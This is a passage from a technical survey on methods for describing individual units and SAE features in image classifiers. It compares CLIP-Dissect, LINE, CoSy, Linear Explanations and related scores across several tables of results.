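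The results for the methods based on language models are more surprising. Describe-and-Dissect clearly beat CLIP-Dissect when raters saw only the most activating pictures, but here the two are close on ResNet-50 and CLIP-Dissect is well ahead on the transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because descriptions based on the most activating pictures are often too specific to cover weaker activations, and because the quality of language models' descriptions varies more from unit to unit. The study estimates that describing every unit in the ResNet-50 layer takes about 5 minutes with CLIP-Dissect, but 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours with MAIA, which both use language models.

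All of the correlations are low. A description with a correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors lower the figures somewhat, but the scores are also low when SigLIP replaces the raters. With SigLIP, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 on ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect 0.19, Network Dissection 0.12 and MILAN 0.09. Longer descriptions score higher. When Linear Explanations learned from ImageNet's class labels, its score on ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts.

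The automatic ranking mostly matches the human one, which supports using SigLIP when there is no money for raters. The main exception is Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50, which moves from fourth to second among the five methods when people judge the pictures and π is fixed. The ranking may not hold for other units. Network Dissection's vocabulary suits early layers and scene classifiers better than late ImageNet layers, and the researchers expect methods based on language models to do better on SAE features. Ordinary raters may also favour simple descriptions over ones that need expert knowledge.

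The choice of score affects both which labels a method finds and how the method ranks. LINE searches for concepts whose generated pictures activate a unit strongly, which suits AUC and MAD. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that, across LINE's labels, these two scores correlate only weakly with the correlation score. They say this is why a version of LINE limited to a fixed vocabulary sometimes has a higher correlation score than full LINE.

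### Statistical guarantees

A description could also score high only because of which pictures happen to be in the probing dataset. Significance tests address part of this problem. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examined 64 units and confirmed a label if at least 80% of the pictures found for it activated the unit. Of the 32 units that met this condition, 29 also passed a Mann–Whitney test at the 0.05 level. But the 80% condition measures precision, and a poor description can still pass a significance test. One confirmed unit, labelled "snowy mountain", was active on 95% of the pictures for its label and on 53% of the others. If 1% of all pictures showed snowy mountains, less than 2% of the pictures that activate this unit would show them.

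A Bonferroni correction accounts for a search over many concepts by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. INVERT, which searches 1,473 concepts, would then need p < 0.00003 instead of p < 0.05. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses a correction of this type. It tests whether a unit stands out among all units for a concept and whether the concept stands out among all concepts for the unit, then adjusts the smaller of the two p-values.

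Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and calculate how far a measured score can be from its true value over all pictures of the same kind. They treat labelling as the reverse of training. Training searches for a network that fits a given concept, while labelling searches for a concept that fits a given unit, so results from learning theory carry over. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every concept on a list of size |C| is within

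r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2m) )

of its true value, where m is the effective sample size. It follows that the true score of the chosen concept is at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list. Suppose there are 50,000 pictures and 1,000 concepts, δ is 0.05, and the unit counts as active on 5% of the pictures. The formula then gives these margins r:

| Score | Effective sample size m | Concept in 5% of pictures | Concept in 0.1% of pictures |
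|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all pictures | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Recall | active pictures | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| IoU | pictures that are active or show the concept | at most 0.046 | at most 0.046 |
| Precision | pictures that show the concept | 0.046 | 0.33 |
| Inverse AUC | ρ(1 − ρ) × all pictures | 0.047 | 0.33 |

In the last row, ρ is the share of pictures that show the concept. For a rare concept, the guarantee for inverse AUC allows the chosen label to score 0.65 below the best one, which is too loose to be useful when guessing scores 0.5. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, inverse AUC and precision (which they call recall) were also much less reliable than IoU for a concept in 0.1% of pictures.

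Accuracy has the smallest margin, but it fails both sanity tests. If a unit is active on exactly the 0.1% of pictures that show its concept, the correct label has an accuracy of 1, and a label that fits no picture has an accuracy of 0.999, well within the guaranteed 0.02 of the best score. A small margin is therefore useful only if the score separates good descriptions from bad ones. The guarantee also requires the pictures to be a random sample and the concept vector to be correct.

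Yan and colleagues also measure how much a label depends on which pictures are in the probing dataset. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, draws 100 new datasets from it, each the same size, with some pictures repeated and others missing. It labels the unit once with each dataset, then collects the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 results. If 60 datasets gave "dog", 30 "puppy" and 7 "wolf", the unit would get all three labels. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable and concrete, while CLIP-Dissect's were more varied and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

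The researchers derive a minimum probability that such a set contains the correct concept, but the formula in the main text differs from the one in the appendix. The proof treats the 100 results as independent, although they all come from the same original pictures. It also assumes that the correct concept is on the list and scores higher than every other concept by a fixed margin. For INVERT's "African chameleon" unit, the correct concept was not on the list, because ImageNet had no "Chinese text" category. Resampling the ImageNet pictures could have shown whether the chameleon label was stable, but could not have produced the correct label.

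## Can newly generated images show whether a description is right?

Most of the scores in the previous section depend on knowing which pictures show the concept, but there may be no annotated photographs for a free-form description. A text-to-image generator can make the pictures instead, as it does when Describe-and-Dissect and LINE choose their labels. The test is whether these pictures activate the unit more strongly than ordinary photographs do. In *CoSy* (Concept Synthesis), Kopf and colleagues made this test into a benchmark for descriptions from any method.

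### The CoSy test

To test a description, CoSy

1. inserts it into the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" and has Stable Diffusion XL generate 50 pictures;
2. runs these pictures and a control set of real photographs through the network, averaging the unit's feature map to get one activation per picture;
3. compares the two sets of activations using two scores.

The control set is the validation split of the dataset the network was trained on. For networks trained on scenes, the prompt is "photo of [concept]", because close-ups suit objects better than places.

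The first score is the AUC that INVERT uses, with the generated pictures counted as showing the concept and the control photographs as lacking it. The second is the mean activation difference (MAD), which CoSy divides by the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose three control photographs give activations of 1, 2 and 3, and two generated pictures give 2.5 and 5.5. The generated picture has the higher activation in 5 of the 6 pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The means are 2 and 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the MAD is 2. If the 5.5 were 11.5, the MAD would rise to 5 and the AUC would stay the same.

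Kopf and colleagues checked the test on output units, whose correct labels are known, using 50 classes and four ImageNet classifiers. The average AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for the correct class names and 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen ones. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and close to zero for random ones. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. For six classes, the researchers repeated the test with ten random seeds, and the AUC hardly changed.

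So the test can distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, at least for common objects. Choosing between a correct label and one that is slightly too narrow or too broad is harder, and these checks don't cover it.

### How three methods ranked

Kopf and colleagues then tested labels from MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT for 50 random units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. INVERT could use only single concepts. Each cell gives the average AUC, then the average MAD.

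| Network, training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
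| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four of the six networks and ties on a fifth, probably partly because it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect has a higher MAD than INVERT on five of the six.

MILAN scores lowest in every comparison, and on ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet its descriptions do no better than random ones. Many, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", are hard for a generator to draw. The low scores could therefore reflect the generator's limits as much as MILAN's. Kopf and colleagues accept this in part, but argue that a description people can't easily picture is also a poor one. That seems fair for "similar patterns" but less so for "white areas", which may be exactly what a unit responds to.

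In a separate comparison across the layers of a ResNet-18, all methods scored lower in the early layers. FALCON, which matches image crops to captions, scored about as low there as MILAN. By default, FALCON labels only the units that it can match well. This left 27 units in three layers, so the researchers turned off its filters to get enough units for a random sample. FALCON still scored below INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on the 27 units that passed its filters.

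### Why narrow descriptions pass

AUC (called inverse AUC in the previous section) and MAD both fail the sanity tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, because neither score reliably falls when a description becomes too narrow. Suppose that 1% of the control photographs for the pet unit show a pet. The prompt "dog" produces 50 dogs, which all activate the unit, while almost all the controls leave it inactive, so the AUC is above 0.99. The correct description, "pet", gets the same score. "Animal" does worse, because if half of the generated animals aren't pets, the AUC drops to about 0.75. The test can therefore detect a description that is too broad, but it can't detect that "dog" is too narrow, because it never generates the cats that "dog" leaves out.

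One of CoSy's own checks illustrates the problem. The control set contains real photographs of the class being tested, which the test wrongly treats as pictures without it. When Kopf and colleagues removed these photographs, the AUC of the correct labels stayed the same to two decimal places on all four networks, so this kind of mistake is harmless. But the AUC would be just as insensitive to a similar number of photographs of something else that activates the unit but is missing from the label.

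The two groups want different things from a description. Kopf and colleagues assume that it should describe an input that strongly activates the unit, and "dog" does this for the pet unit. For Oikarinen and colleagues, "dog" fails because it implies that cats shouldn't activate the unit. Their framework does allow generated pictures, which meet their advice to score a description on new data. Kopf and colleagues call for further measures of quality alongside AUC and MAD.

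Replacing the AUC with IoU or correlation wouldn't be enough to fix CoSy. These scores would rightly penalise the description "dog" for the real cats among the controls, but they would also penalise it for the real dogs, because CoSy counts every control photograph as lacking the concept. Fixing this would require labelling the controls, which generating pictures was meant to avoid.

### LINE's results on the benchmark

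Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy to compare LINE with three other methods on 100 units from each of six networks. They also measured the correlation between each unit's activation on real photographs and SigLIP's estimate of how well the unit's label fits each photograph, because AUC and MAD fail the sanity tests. Their table prints the correlations in tenths, so an entry of 0.81 means 0.081. (Another table in the paper has an entry of 1.11, which is too high for an unscaled correlation.) Each cell below gives the AUC, then the correlation on the usual scale.

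| Network, training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |
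| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.94 / 0.026 | 0.74 / 0.007 | 0.79 / 0.023 | 0.64 / 0.008 |
| DINOv3, LVD-1689M | 0.94 / 0.032 | 0.76 / 0.009 | 0.76 / 0.024 | 0.62 / 0.011 |

LINE has the highest AUC in every row, but all the correlations are tiny. Even at the highest correlation, 0.081, the label accounts for less than 1% of the variation in activation. For CLIP-Dissect on a late layer of ResNet-50, this table has a correlation of 0.033, while Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, who also used SigLIP, measured 0.19. The studies used different samples of units and may have converted SigLIP's output into predictions differently, so it is safer to compare correlations only within one study.

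Describe-and-Dissect has the highest correlation on both networks trained on Places365. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that LINE has the highest average correlation overall, but that average includes the two transformers, where a bug in the Describe-and-Dissect code affected its results. On the four ResNets alone, the average correlations are nearly equal, at 0.058 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.056 for LINE. LINE has the higher AUC on those four networks, at 0.95 compared with 0.83.

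Part of that lead probably comes from LINE's search, which favours labels that do well on AUC. LINE and CoSy also share a generator, Stable Diffusion XL. To see how much this matters, the researchers had LINE search with pictures from FLUX instead and kept Stable Diffusion XL for CoSy. LINE's average AUC fell slightly, from 0.95 to 0.93, and the correlation barely changed. LINE still had a higher AUC than the other methods on every network, but changing the generator doesn't remove the advantage LINE gets from its search.

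The word lists also matter. CLIP-Dissect's AUC on ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 0.95 in *CoSy*, where its list included the ImageNet class names, and 0.87 here, where it didn't. LINE starts its search from those names. Some of the difference between these scores may come from the choice of units, but the gap between CLIP-Dissect and LINE would probably be smaller if both could use the same words.

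An AUC this high also leaves little room to show improvement. Joining LINE's three best concepts for each unit into one description raised the AUC on the same ResNet-50 only from 0.97 to 0.98, but raised the correlation by more than a third, from 0.081 to 0.111.

### Removing the concept from a photograph

A unit labelled "cow" might really respond to grass. CoSy would probably give the label a high score anyway, because image generators tend to draw cows on grass. A MAIA agent could expose the mistake by editing the cow out of a photograph and finding that the activation stays high.

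Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE's labels for units of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. They gave photographs that strongly activated a unit to an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, and told it to remove whatever the label named. Removing a volcano brought one unit's activation close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. Removing or altering a barometer lowered a third unit's activation.

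These are selected examples, and others in the paper are less clear. The editor sometimes left part of the object in place or changed something unrelated. For one unit, the activation rose on one of six edited photographs. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution from the originals, which the researchers suspect can lower the activation by itself. A useful control would be to remove a different object from the same photograph and see whether the activation falls as much.

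Editing images doesn't reveal when a label is too narrow. Removing the dog from a photograph would lower the pet unit's activation, so the label "dog" would pass the test.

### Letting the unit direct the generator

Activation maximisation starts from the unit instead of a description, and searches for a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Early versions adjusted the pixels directly and often produced unnatural pictures that were hard to interpret.

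Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks*, adjusted the input of a separate generator instead. If the generator G turns a code z into a picture, and a is the unit's activation on that picture, the search looks for the z that maximises

a(G(z))

It does this by gradient ascent. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in each number of z would affect the activation, then moves z in the direction that raises it fastest. The generator was trained to produce natural-looking pictures, so the results look more like photographs than images made by changing the pixels directly.

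Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer (Pennisi and colleagues) and DEXTER (Carnemolla and colleagues), apply the same idea to diffusion models. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, both optimise the text prompt, so the search begins to resemble a search for a description. Both also need to pass gradients through the generator and the network under study, which takes a lot of memory and often limits them to older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. LINE doesn't use gradients, so it can work with newer generators.

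Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the three methods on units of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. DiffExplainer's pictures often activated the units most, but they contained visual noise that was hard to interpret. LINE's pictures were easier to interpret and on average activated the units more than DEXTER's. So the picture that activates a unit most can be a poor basis for naming it.

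The researchers also compared labels from LINE and DEXTER for 15 units linked to the classes "jeep", "daisy" and "rifle", and described the agreement as strong. About half the pairs do agree, such as "pistol" and "revolver". Others have little in common:

| Class | DEXTER's label | LINE's label |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep | truck | European fire salamander |
| Daisy | flower | sulphur-crested cockatoo |
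| Rifle | rifle | grand piano |

One label in each pair may be wrong. Or both kinds of picture may activate the unit, since a search for a maximum can stop at the first good answer it finds.

### Descriptions of modelled monkey neurons

The same kind of test has been useful in neuroscience. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) wrote and tested descriptions for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, an early and a middle stage of the macaque visual system. They tested the pictures on "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's recorded responses, rather than on live monkeys. For V4, each modelled neuron is a weighted combination of units in a ResNet-50, so it also counts as a unit in the broad sense used in this field.

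For each neuron, the researchers

1. ran 1.2 million ImageNet pictures through the twin and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses;
2. had Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, caption them in detail and summarise the captions into a description;
3. had Imagen 4.0 generate new pictures from prompts based on the description;
4. rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the version with the highest predicted response.

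The last step was necessary because the descriptions were often right about what excited a neuron but vague about its size, angle or position.

For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the best picture scored above the 95th percentile of the twin's responses to natural images, compared with 8.8% for random pictures adjusted in the same way. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 84.4% and 0%. The results for exciting V1 neurons were almost the same.

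The researchers also described what suppresses a neuron, using the 15 pictures with the lowest predicted responses. A generated picture brought the response below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested, but for only 56.6% of those in V1. V1 neurons respond to details such as the exact angle and spacing of lines, which are hard to put into words and hard for a generator to draw. Lad and colleagues can't tell which of these two difficulties caused the weaker result.

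The test is lenient in two ways. First, it counts only the best generated picture, so a vague description can pass if one of its pictures happens to suit the neuron. If the random baseline had also counted the best of ten pictures, about 40% of neurons would have passed by chance, even without rotation or resizing. The reported 8.8% therefore probably comes from a stricter rule, so the comparison may make the descriptions look better than they are. Second, the 95th percentile is a low threshold. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million ImageNet pictures exceed it, while the description was based on the top 15. Even so, the result at the 99th percentile is too strong for either problem to explain.

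The descriptions are less certain to hold for the monkeys' own neurons. The researchers kept only neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 but only 52% in V4. The training data of the captioner, the generator and the V4 twin also overlap heavily with ImageNet, the collection used to find the pictures. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could partly explain why the models' results agree. They call for tests on other kinds of images and on live animals.

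### When the generator gets it wrong

A low score can result from a problem with the generator rather than the description, as with LINE's "weighted axis", and the activations alone can't show which is responsible. Someone can look at the pictures for one unit, but this isn't practical for thousands. If real photographs of the concept exist, an embedding such as CLIP can be used to compare them with the generated images. Kopf and colleagues did this for 50 ImageNet classes and found an average similarity of 0.72 with their standard prompt and 0.64 when they asked for a painting. For an unusual phrase, there may be no photographs to compare with.

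A high score is easier to interpret, since the pictures did activate the unit. But the cause could be something the generator added, such as the grass under a cow. Prompts that place the concept in unusual surroundings, as MAIA's sometimes do, can rule out some of these causes.

A sample of 50 generated pictures also has less variety than its size suggests. With the standard prompt, pictures of the same class had an average similarity of 0.89 to one another, well above their similarity to real photographs. Kopf and colleagues also generated pictures for "ladybug", "pug" and the increasingly general categories above them, up to "entity". They found no link between how general a word was and how much its pictures varied, but they tried only two such chains of words. If the result holds more widely, a test of "animal" could consist of 50 pictures of much the same animal, and the score would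 depend on which animal the generator drew.

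## Does one unit have one meaning?

All the methods so far look for words that fit a single unit, which is only worthwhile if single units are sensible things to describe. A layer might instead represent each concept by a combination of units, with every unit contributing a little to many concepts. The evidence is mixed. Units match concepts much better than random combinations of units do, but many units respond to several unrelated things, and the pictures that most activate them often don't show this.

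### Rotating a layer

In a layer with 256 channels, the activations at one position are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, and each unit is one axis of that space. An earlier study found no difference in meaning between single units and random combinations of them. If that were generally true, labels for units would be arbitrary, because any other set of axes could be labeled equally well.

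Bau and colleagues tested this in *Network Dissection*, using the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They randomly rotated the layer's activation space, which replaced each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256 units, and then labelled the mixtures as if they were units.

With only two units, one for dogs (activation d) and one for cars (activation c), a rotation by 45 degrees gives the mixtures 0.71(d − c) and 0.71(d + c). One rises for dogs and falls for cars, and the other rises for both. No information is lost, since adding the mixtures and multiplying by 0.71 gives d again. The same holds for 256 units. If r is the list of activations, Q the rotation and g the rest of the network, then

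g(QᵀQr) = g(r)

where Qᵀ is the opposite rotation. The rotated layer therefore supports exactly the same accuracy as the original. This follows from the algebra, so the researchers didn't need to measure it.

The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further the more they rotated the layer. So training lines up concepts with single units, at least in this layer, but a network can classify equally well without that alignment. The alignment probably arises because the network replaces negative values with zero separately for each unit, which treats the original axes differently from other directions.

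The experiment doesn't show that each unit has only one meaning. Network Dissection keeps only the concept that best matches a unit, so a unit that responds to both dogs and cupcakes can still count as a detector. The experiment also compares units only with random directions, and more carefully chosen directions might match concepts better than the units do.

### Units with several meanings

MILAN's unit for dog faces and cupcakes is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. Such units made up 31% of Mu and Andreas's sample. A high activation in a polysemantic unit isn't enough to tell which of its concepts is present, although later layers may be able to distinguish them using the activations of other units.

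A unit can also seem to have a single meaning because of the data used to study it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked what songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the paper found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

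They trace this partly to the collections, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A neuron's top sentences therefore come from a different region for each collection. Neighbouring sentences in that space tend to be similar, so each group of top sentences has something in common, whatever the neuron represents.

Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the groups of sentences picked at random. The tests differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the rotation experiment. Finding any pattern that ten sentences share is much easier than matching the outlines of a listed concept across a whole collection of pictures. BERT may also lack the alignment that Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet.

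The same problem can arise in vision, as it did for the unit that INVERT first labelled "African chameleon" and then "Chinese text".

### Selective units and important units

A clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a unit matters to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored how strongly each unit favours one class:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

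Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average on all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's error increased.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from switching it off was only 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 classifier it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so selective units were if anything less important. In an ImageNet classifier, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues therefore warn that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

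However, they measured selectivity for classes, and note that the result may not hold for features such as textures or parts. They also measured the error over all classes together, so removing a unit that matters for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can ruin accuracy on that class and still barely change the total error.

### What the top 15 pictures leave out

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the pictures that activate it most. They set each unit's activation in a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each picture in the ImageNet validation set. The table shows the average share of the total change that came from each unit's top pictures.

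| Top pictures included | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 14% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 39% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 85% |

Each of the top 15 pictures has about nine times the effect of an average picture, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the total effect. MILAN bases its descriptions on these 15 pictures, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100.

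The figures would matter less if weaker activations came from the same kind of picture as the strongest ones. This is roughly true of unit 140 in the last group of layers, which responds mostly to birds, though to different kinds at different levels of activation. But unit 136's highest activations come from snow and skiing, and its lower ones from dogs and similar animals. ImageNet has a class for dog sleds, so the two groups may be more related than they look, but someone who saw only the top 15 pictures would have no reason to mention dogs.

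The table probably overstates how much a description could capture. It adds up every change regardless of direction, including many tiny ones that may follow no pattern a person could name.

Relying on a few pictures also makes descriptions easy to manipulate. Oikarinen and Weng cite two 2023 studies, by Nanfack and colleagues and by Srivastava and colleagues, which found that explanations based on the highest activations are not robust. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) found that feature visualisations, the pictures made by activation maximisation, can be misleading in the same way. Top pictures may be weak evidence partly because, as the table suggests, a unit could respond differently to 15 pictures and otherwise work almost exactly as before. An auditor inspecting someone else's network therefore needs more evidence than either kind of picture provides. Oikarinen and Weng hope that descriptions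 of the whole range of activations will be harder to manipulate, but they didn't test this.

### Describing a unit as a weighted sum

Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's own method, predicts a unit's activation on picture x from its weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = Σ w(i) · P(c(i) | x)

where P(c(i) | x) is the probability that x shows concept c(i), and w(i) is the concept's weight. To find the concepts and weights, the method

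1. has SigLIP estimate these probabilities for every picture and thousands of concepts, including class names, Broden's labels and common nouns;
2. fits weights that predict the unit's activation on all training pictures, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero;
3. builds a short list one concept at a time, trying the ten candidates with the highest weights and keeping the one that improves the prediction most.

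The list ends at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would add too little. A second version uses the dataset's own labels instead of SigLIP. Its formula for unit 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the formulas on pictures the method had not used, and they estimated the probabilities with a different SigLIP model. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations in the second-to-last layer of each network.

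| Network, training data | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations, dataset labels | Linear Explanations, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On ResNet-50, this raises the share of variation that a description explains from about 4% to 14%. The test uses SigLIP on both sides, which may inflate the figures in the last column, but the advantage remained when a model from another family made the predictions.

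A harder test replaces the unit's activation with the prediction and runs the rest of the network. The score is 1 if the network's error on each picture stays the same, and 0 if the prediction does no better than the unit's average activation. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.073, against 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.017 for Network Dissection and 0.014 for MILAN. The weighted sums scored more than three times as high as the best older method, but they still miss over 90% of what the unit contributes to the network's output.

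### Replacing neurons with SAE features

Instead of giving a unit a longer description, researchers can replace the layer's units with SAE features, which may be easier to describe. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP's image network and measured how similar the pictures that activate each unit are. Their monosemanticity score is a weighted average over all pairs of pictures i and j:

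MS = Σ a(i) a(j) s(i, j) / Σ a(i) a(j)

Here s(i, j) is the similarity of the two pictures in the embedding of DINOv2, another image network, and a(i) is the unit's activation on picture i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but rarely active features could not then reach the scores in its tables.)

The best of CLIP's original units scored 0.01. The best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many features as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The average SAE feature scored much lower. In CLIP's last layer, SAE features averaged at most 0.23, compared with 0.0135 for the original units.

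The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because some of the SAEs' advantage comes from sparsity itself. An SAE feature is zero on most pictures, so only the pictures that activate it affect its score. An original unit has some activation on every picture, and an ordinary picture might end up at 0.5 after rescaling. Suppose such a unit is most active on 10 pictures of parrots out of 10,000. The 45 pairs of parrots have a total weight of 45, and all the other pairs together have a weight of about 12.5 million. The score would be low even though the top pictures all show parrots. The original units' scores are also nearly identical to one another, which suggests that the measure can't distinguish between them.

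Pach and colleagues also checked the score against human judgement. For 1,000 pairs of units, people saw the 16 pictures that activated each unit most strongly and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Their choices agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was only 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. Because people saw only the top pictures, the check doesn't establish whether a unit keeps its meaning at weaker activations.

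Forcing features on gives separate evidence that they are meaningful. The researchers connected an SAE to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They showed it a white image and asked it to name what was in the image in one word, while forcing on 1,000 features one at a time. The similarity between the answer and the feature's top pictures rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, a random class name scores 0.185 and the correct one 0.283.

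Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for features in DINOv2 that match broader categories. They counted a feature as a match if it was active on almost exactly the ImageNet classes in one category of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. None of the 61,440 original units matched a category, but 479 of the 491,520 SAE features did, including features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. This was clearly better than the 6 matches among the same number of random directions, but still only about one SAE feature in a thousand.

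### Split, unused and unstable features

SAEs with clearer features reproduce CLIP's activations less accurately. Pach and colleagues varied K, the number of features the SAE may use per picture, and measured how much of the variation in CLIP's activations the SAE reproduced.

| K | Average monosemanticity | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 67% |
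| 50 | 0.07 | 75% |

The part of a vector that an SAE fails to reproduce can matter for the network's task. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's picture vectors with SAE reconstructions, which usually lowered its accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 57% to below 40%. They argue that the features most useful for reconstruction need not be the most useful for the task. When Olson and colleagues trained new classifiers on SAE features, ImageNet accuracy rose from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP but fell from 80.1% to 78.3% for a ResNet.

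Sparsity can also break concepts up. An SAE may learn separate features for dog breeds and none for dogs in general, which researchers call feature splitting. In feature absorption, the SAE has a general dog feature, but it stays off for dalmatians because the dalmatian feature activates instead. *C2R* (2026) argues mathematically that common sparsity rules favour both outcomes, since using one specific feature is sparser than using a general and a specific one together. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), splitting often continues as SAEs grow. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the opposite problem, where a feature merges independent concepts. For example, an SAE may learn one feature for red triangles instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle".

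Pach and colleagues found that only about 0.02% of pairs of features shared any of their top 16 pictures, and took this as evidence that the features are distinct. But this low overlap doesn't rule out splitting, because features for two breeds of dog would have no top pictures in common.

Many SAE features never activate. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs of the same design on many networks and finds that the share of unused features ranges from under 5% to over 95%. With the best settings, the SAEs had no unused features on any of the language models, but on many vision models most features were still unused. Unused features don't harm a catalogue, but they leave the SAE with far fewer features than its size suggests.

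The features also depend on chance. *Aligned Training* (2026) notes that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn quite different features. Two researchers who study the same original unit can compare their descriptions directly, because the unit is a fixed part of the network, but if they each train an SAE, they may have no matching feature to compare.

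## What happens to a classifier when described units are switched off?

A description can be right about what activates a unit without showing how the classifier uses that unit. Switching the unit off, called ablation, can test how it is used. If a unit for snow helps the network recognise ski resorts, switching it off should reduce accuracy on ski resorts more than on bedrooms.

### Removing the units behind one scene

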